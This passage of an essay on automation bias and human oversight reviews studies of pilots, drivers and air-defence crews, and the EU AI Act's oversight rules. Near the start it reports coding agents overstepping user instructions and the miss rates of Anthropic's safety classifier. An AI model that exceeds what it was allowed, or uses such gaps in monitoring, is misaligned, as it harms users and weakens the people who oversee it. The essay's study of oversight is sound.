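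Evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model graded the harm.

The main objection to using a monitor is that it is another automated system that somebody has to supervise. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The program that Hossain and colleagues built to detect violations missed 13 of 120, and they point out that a violation it misses never reaches the reviewer's screen. Users may then treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, as the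 officers of the Royal Majesty did.

Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. That is sensible, but they will have to do these rare reviews carefully after the monitor has taken over the everyday reviews that gave them practice.

In most of the errors Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. This suggests that asking the user what she authorised would be a better use of her attention, since she knows and could often answer in a second. The hard part is deciding when to ask. The quick first stage of the two-stage classifier missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases when used alone, but it also flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Sending every flag to the user would mean about 850 needless questions in 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with about 40 needless blocks under the full system. Asking only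 about flagged actions that she couldn't undo would reduce the number of questions, but the software would have to identify those actions.

Supervising a monitor may still take much less work than supervising every agent. A small team can test the monitor by planting dangerous commands and counting how many it blocks, then correct it for all its users. A user who approves commands by hand protects only her own work. But the team can plant only the kinds of dangerous commands it has thought of, and if the monitor misses a kind, every user who relies on it is exposed.

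## What helps supervisors step in when they should?

Planting errors in an automated system can train its supervisors as well as test the software that monitors it. Supervisors who have seen a system fail may check it more carefully than those who have only heard that it can.

### Warnings and practice failures

In her follow-up with 144 students, Skitka varied the instructions and the crew size. She told some students that they could check the computer against the gauges and map, and others that they must. The rest also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The computer then gave each crew six wrong instructions.

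| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about errors significantly reduced how often students followed the computer's wrong instructions. Students who had just had the lesson still followed 43% of those instructions, and it had no effect on omission errors. Ordering students to check made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the computer.

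Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared warning people that an automated aid might fail with also letting them experience its failures. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a program that announced and diagnosed faults. All 23 people in the analysis were told that the program might fail. During training, about half of them also encountered two faults that it did not announce, and the experimenters made sure they knew about these misses.

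In the test, the program handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alert for the tenth. Of the people who had only heard a warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with such failures. At the next failure of this kind, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing the first failure had brought the warned group almost level. Practice therefore helps most with the first real failure, which may be the only one in a power station or an aircraft.

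The benefit didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. When the program later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the program was silent. Trainers therefore have to stage each kind of failure that matters, which they can't do for failures nobody has foreseen.

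It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar task. The program gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. For all of them, it was then right either 5 or 20 times in a row before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | Accepted it, with no earlier failure | Accepted it, after an earlier failure |
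|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure cut the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from the shorter sessions, which could mean that the lesson fades, but the numbers are too small to be sure. How often students checked the readings, however, suggests that the lesson lasts. In the longer sessions, those who had met an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap didn't shrink over two hours, even though their trust in the program partly recovered.

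Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have exposed it. Four of those five apparently hadn't taken in what they saw, so training them to open more readings would not have helped.

The results were less encouraging after a longer delay. In another process control experiment, 45 people returned a week after training. Those who had practised with silent failures were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the session.

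Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a fall from 80% to 18% is still worthwhile. Employers could also keep staging failures after training ends, as airports do for X-ray screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. Each staged failure takes up working time, and staff must be able to tell quickly afterwards that it was a test.

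### Making people answer for their accuracy

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

In *Automation Bias*, the 1998 study in which pilots shut down a healthy engine, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this only when they searched the data afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Airline pilots already know they could die in a crash, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more responsible.

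A third experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. But people have plenty of reason to doubt an aid that is wrong four times in ten, so this is weak evidence about whether accountability helps when an aid fails once a month.

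Accountability could also backfire if employers punish people for overruling a machine that turns out to be right. An employee would then be safer following the machine, even when she has good reason to doubt it.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A designer can make people think before they see a recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this online with 199 people, who had to replace ingredients in meals to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

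These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to people who don't, though the second group may need it most.

In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found another drawback. Radiologists who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording the provisional reading didn't make them slower.

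Whether deciding first improves results depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, and deciding first leads people to reject an extra 20% of its wrong answers and an extra 2% of its right ones. They will avoid one error (20% of 5) but introduce almost two (2% of 95). If the AI is right in only 70 cases, they will avoid six errors and introduce between one and two. These figures assume that people who reject a wrong answer find the right one, so they overstate the benefit. Deciding first is therefore more useful with a mediocre AI than with an excellent one, unless the excellent AI's rare errors are much more harmful.

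### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint results.

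Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make its answers easier to check. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested which exit a maze led to. When the maze was hard, marking the route helped people catch wrong answers, because following a marked route is much easier than solving the maze.

A good explanation therefore makes more checks worth the effort. A display that shows which headings would cause a collision makes it easier for a pilot to check a computer's advice. A paragraph explaining why a patient probably has a certain disease helps much less, because the doctor still needs to examine the patient to find out if it is right.

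### Returning the task to the person

Automation can return a task to people at intervals to keep them practised and alert. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) reviews several experiments that tried this. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported in 1996 that people monitored automation better after they had temporarily been given control than when the automation ran throughout.

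Switching between manual and automatic control has drawbacks of its own. In 1995 Stephen Scallen, Peter Hancock and Jacqueline Duley had people do a task that alternated between the two every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but they had to work harder and put one part of the job ahead of the others.

The timing of handovers also matters. In a driving simulator, Natasha Merat and colleagues compared a car that returned control on a fixed schedule with one that did so when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the scheduled handovers. This creates a problem for designers, because drivers are least ready to take over when they have stopped looking at the road, which is also when they most need to be driving again.

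These experiments covered minutes or hours. They can't tell an airline how much manual flying its pilots need each month to keep their skills.

### Cars that monitor their drivers

Around 2017, most of the seven carmakers in Cabrall and colleagues' survey judged drivers' attention mainly from their steering or the car's position in its lane. Only General Motors pointed a camera at the driver. Tesla had the most stages of warning. Two seconds after a first message to hold the wheel, the edge of the display began to flash. Beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. After 30 seconds the car slowed and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive, and after 37 seconds it turned on its hazard lights.

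A sensor in the steering wheel can detect the driver's hands but doesn't measure attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. After the first week, warnings escalated less often. The drivers may have become more attentive, or may only have learned when to nudge the wheel.

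US regulators concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Regulators began investigating the update four months later. Kahn and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that the update's effect was not yet clear, and noted that drivers could ignore some of the new safety features.

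Cameras are harder to fool because they can track a driver's eyes. But a driver can look at the road without noticing that the car has missed a lane marking, much as four of Reichenbach's students looked at the right readings without taking them in.

### Two missile systems, two ways of using them

Organisations can also shape how much people rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and have a mode in which they fire by themselves unless a person stops them.

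| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Made automatic engagement the default in 2002 | Prefers decisions by the crew |
| Practice | Training that critics said relied on "rote drills" | Several sailors help to identify each aircraft, even when the system could do so |
| Accident | Shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people |

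Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, partly because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a mode that required human approval to fire, and a crew member approved the shot. This requirement gave little protection when crews had learned to agree with the system. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays, software and procedures.

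The Aegis failure was nearly the opposite, because the crew would have done better to rely on the system. The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for a fighter. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

The comparison shows that people can use similar automation very differently, but it can't show how much of the difference came from training and doctrine. The accidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars. Patriot also had to stop ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time to think. The Army may have chosen automatic engagement for that reason, in which case the threat shaped both the doctrine and the crews' habits. Two accidents also can't show which approach is safer without a count of how often each service's crews rightly followed or overruled their system.

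The evidence for the Navy's attitude is also incomplete. Kahn and colleagues quote a manual's warning to sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the airliner was lost, so it can't show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned. The same passage includes an instruction to assume that an aircraft is hostile if time is short and it hasn't given the correct reply, so distrust of a machine doesn't necessarily make people slower to shoot.

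A better test would randomly assign similar crews to the two kinds of training, run them through the same simulated attacks, and count both the friendly aircraft they shot down and the enemy missiles they let through.

### Removing the need to watch

If people are poor at monitoring automation, designers can try to avoid giving them that job. After studying videos of people driving with Tesla's Autopilot, Victoria Banks and colleagues argued in 2018 that a car should either do all the driving itself or leave the driver in control of steering, speed or both. Cabrall and colleagues found that few of the studies they surveyed, at most about 5%, proposed avoiding the supervisory role.

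Full automation is feasible when the machine can either handle everything it will meet or reach a safe state without help. A lift can stop and wait for an engineer. A driverless taxi can stay on familiar streets and pull over when it can't handle a situation, though its operator may still employ people to assist it remotely, who are also supervisors. An airliner over the Atlantic can't stop, so if it were fully automated, its computers would have to cope with blocked airspeed probes without help.

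The other possibility is to reverse the roles, so that the person does the work and the machine watches for mistakes. Machines suit this role because they don't get bored. Automatic emergency braking works this way, and Jessica Cicchino estimated in 2017 that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking hit the car in front about half as often as similar cars without them. In a driving simulator, people kept their lane better when automation acted as a backup than when it took turns with them, and they preferred the backup arrangement.

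Having the person do the job while the machine watches for mistakes works only if the person can do it well and fast enough, and the machine can recognise a serious mistake in time to prevent harm. Nobody can aim an interceptor at a ballistic missile by hand, and writing all the code by hand would remove most of the reason for using a coding agent. People can also come to depend on the backup. The officers of the Royal Majesty treated an alarm as their main evidence that the GPS was working, and a driver may follow the car in front more closely because she expects her own car to brake automatically.

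Donald Norman has suggested making a car feel loose and wobbly while it stays precisely under control, so that its driver pays attention. This might work for a while, but it deliberately gives drivers a false mental model of the car. Once they found out, they might also ignore a real wobble.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Where people keep the supervisory role, the law may require that they be able to perform it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

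- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

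An EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties for providers. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Would the person actually step in?

Most of Article 14 concerns what a supervisor is able to do. A provider can quickly demonstrate a stop button, and can show that a supervisor has the authority to reject a recommendation, but neither is evidence that the supervisor would recognise when to step in. Being able to step in was not enough for the crews of the 2003 Patriot batteries, who could have withheld their approval, or for Skitka's students, who could have looked at the gauges.

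The Act's duty to keep people aware of automation bias resembles Skitka's lesson about errors, which reduced one kind of error but not the other. The evidence for the Act's two-person rule is mixed. Skitka's pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, but they shared one task, whereas the Act requires separate checks. Two officers who each compare the faces before learning the other's opinion should do better than her pairs, unless both defer to the same computer.

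Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) say in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* that the Act gives providers limited guidance on how to build effective oversight into a system. They propose automatic checks that hold back doubtful output, such as medication instructions that contradict the prescription, and send it to a person who must review it before release. This would spare reviewers from reading everything, but Jerry and colleagues have not yet tested it with users.

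Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

Gathering such evidence is possible. A provider could plant realistic failures during ordinary work and count how many the supervisors catch. If 29 supervisors each faced one planted failure and all of them caught it, the provider could be 95% confident that people like them catch at least 90% of such failures, because

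0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Showing a rate of 99% in the same way would take 299 supervisors. The provider can't save money by testing one person 29 times, because people become more alert after a failure. In the life-support experiment, 80% of warned participants missed the first silent failure and 22% missed the second.

The supervisors must also not know when the test is coming, and they should face it after a long period without failures. Even then, the result would be an average that applies only to the kinds of failure the provider planted, so it couldn't guarantee that a particular radiologist will catch a particular error at the end of a night shift. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate for catching failures, so a provider who got a poor result would still have to judge whether the oversight was effective enough.
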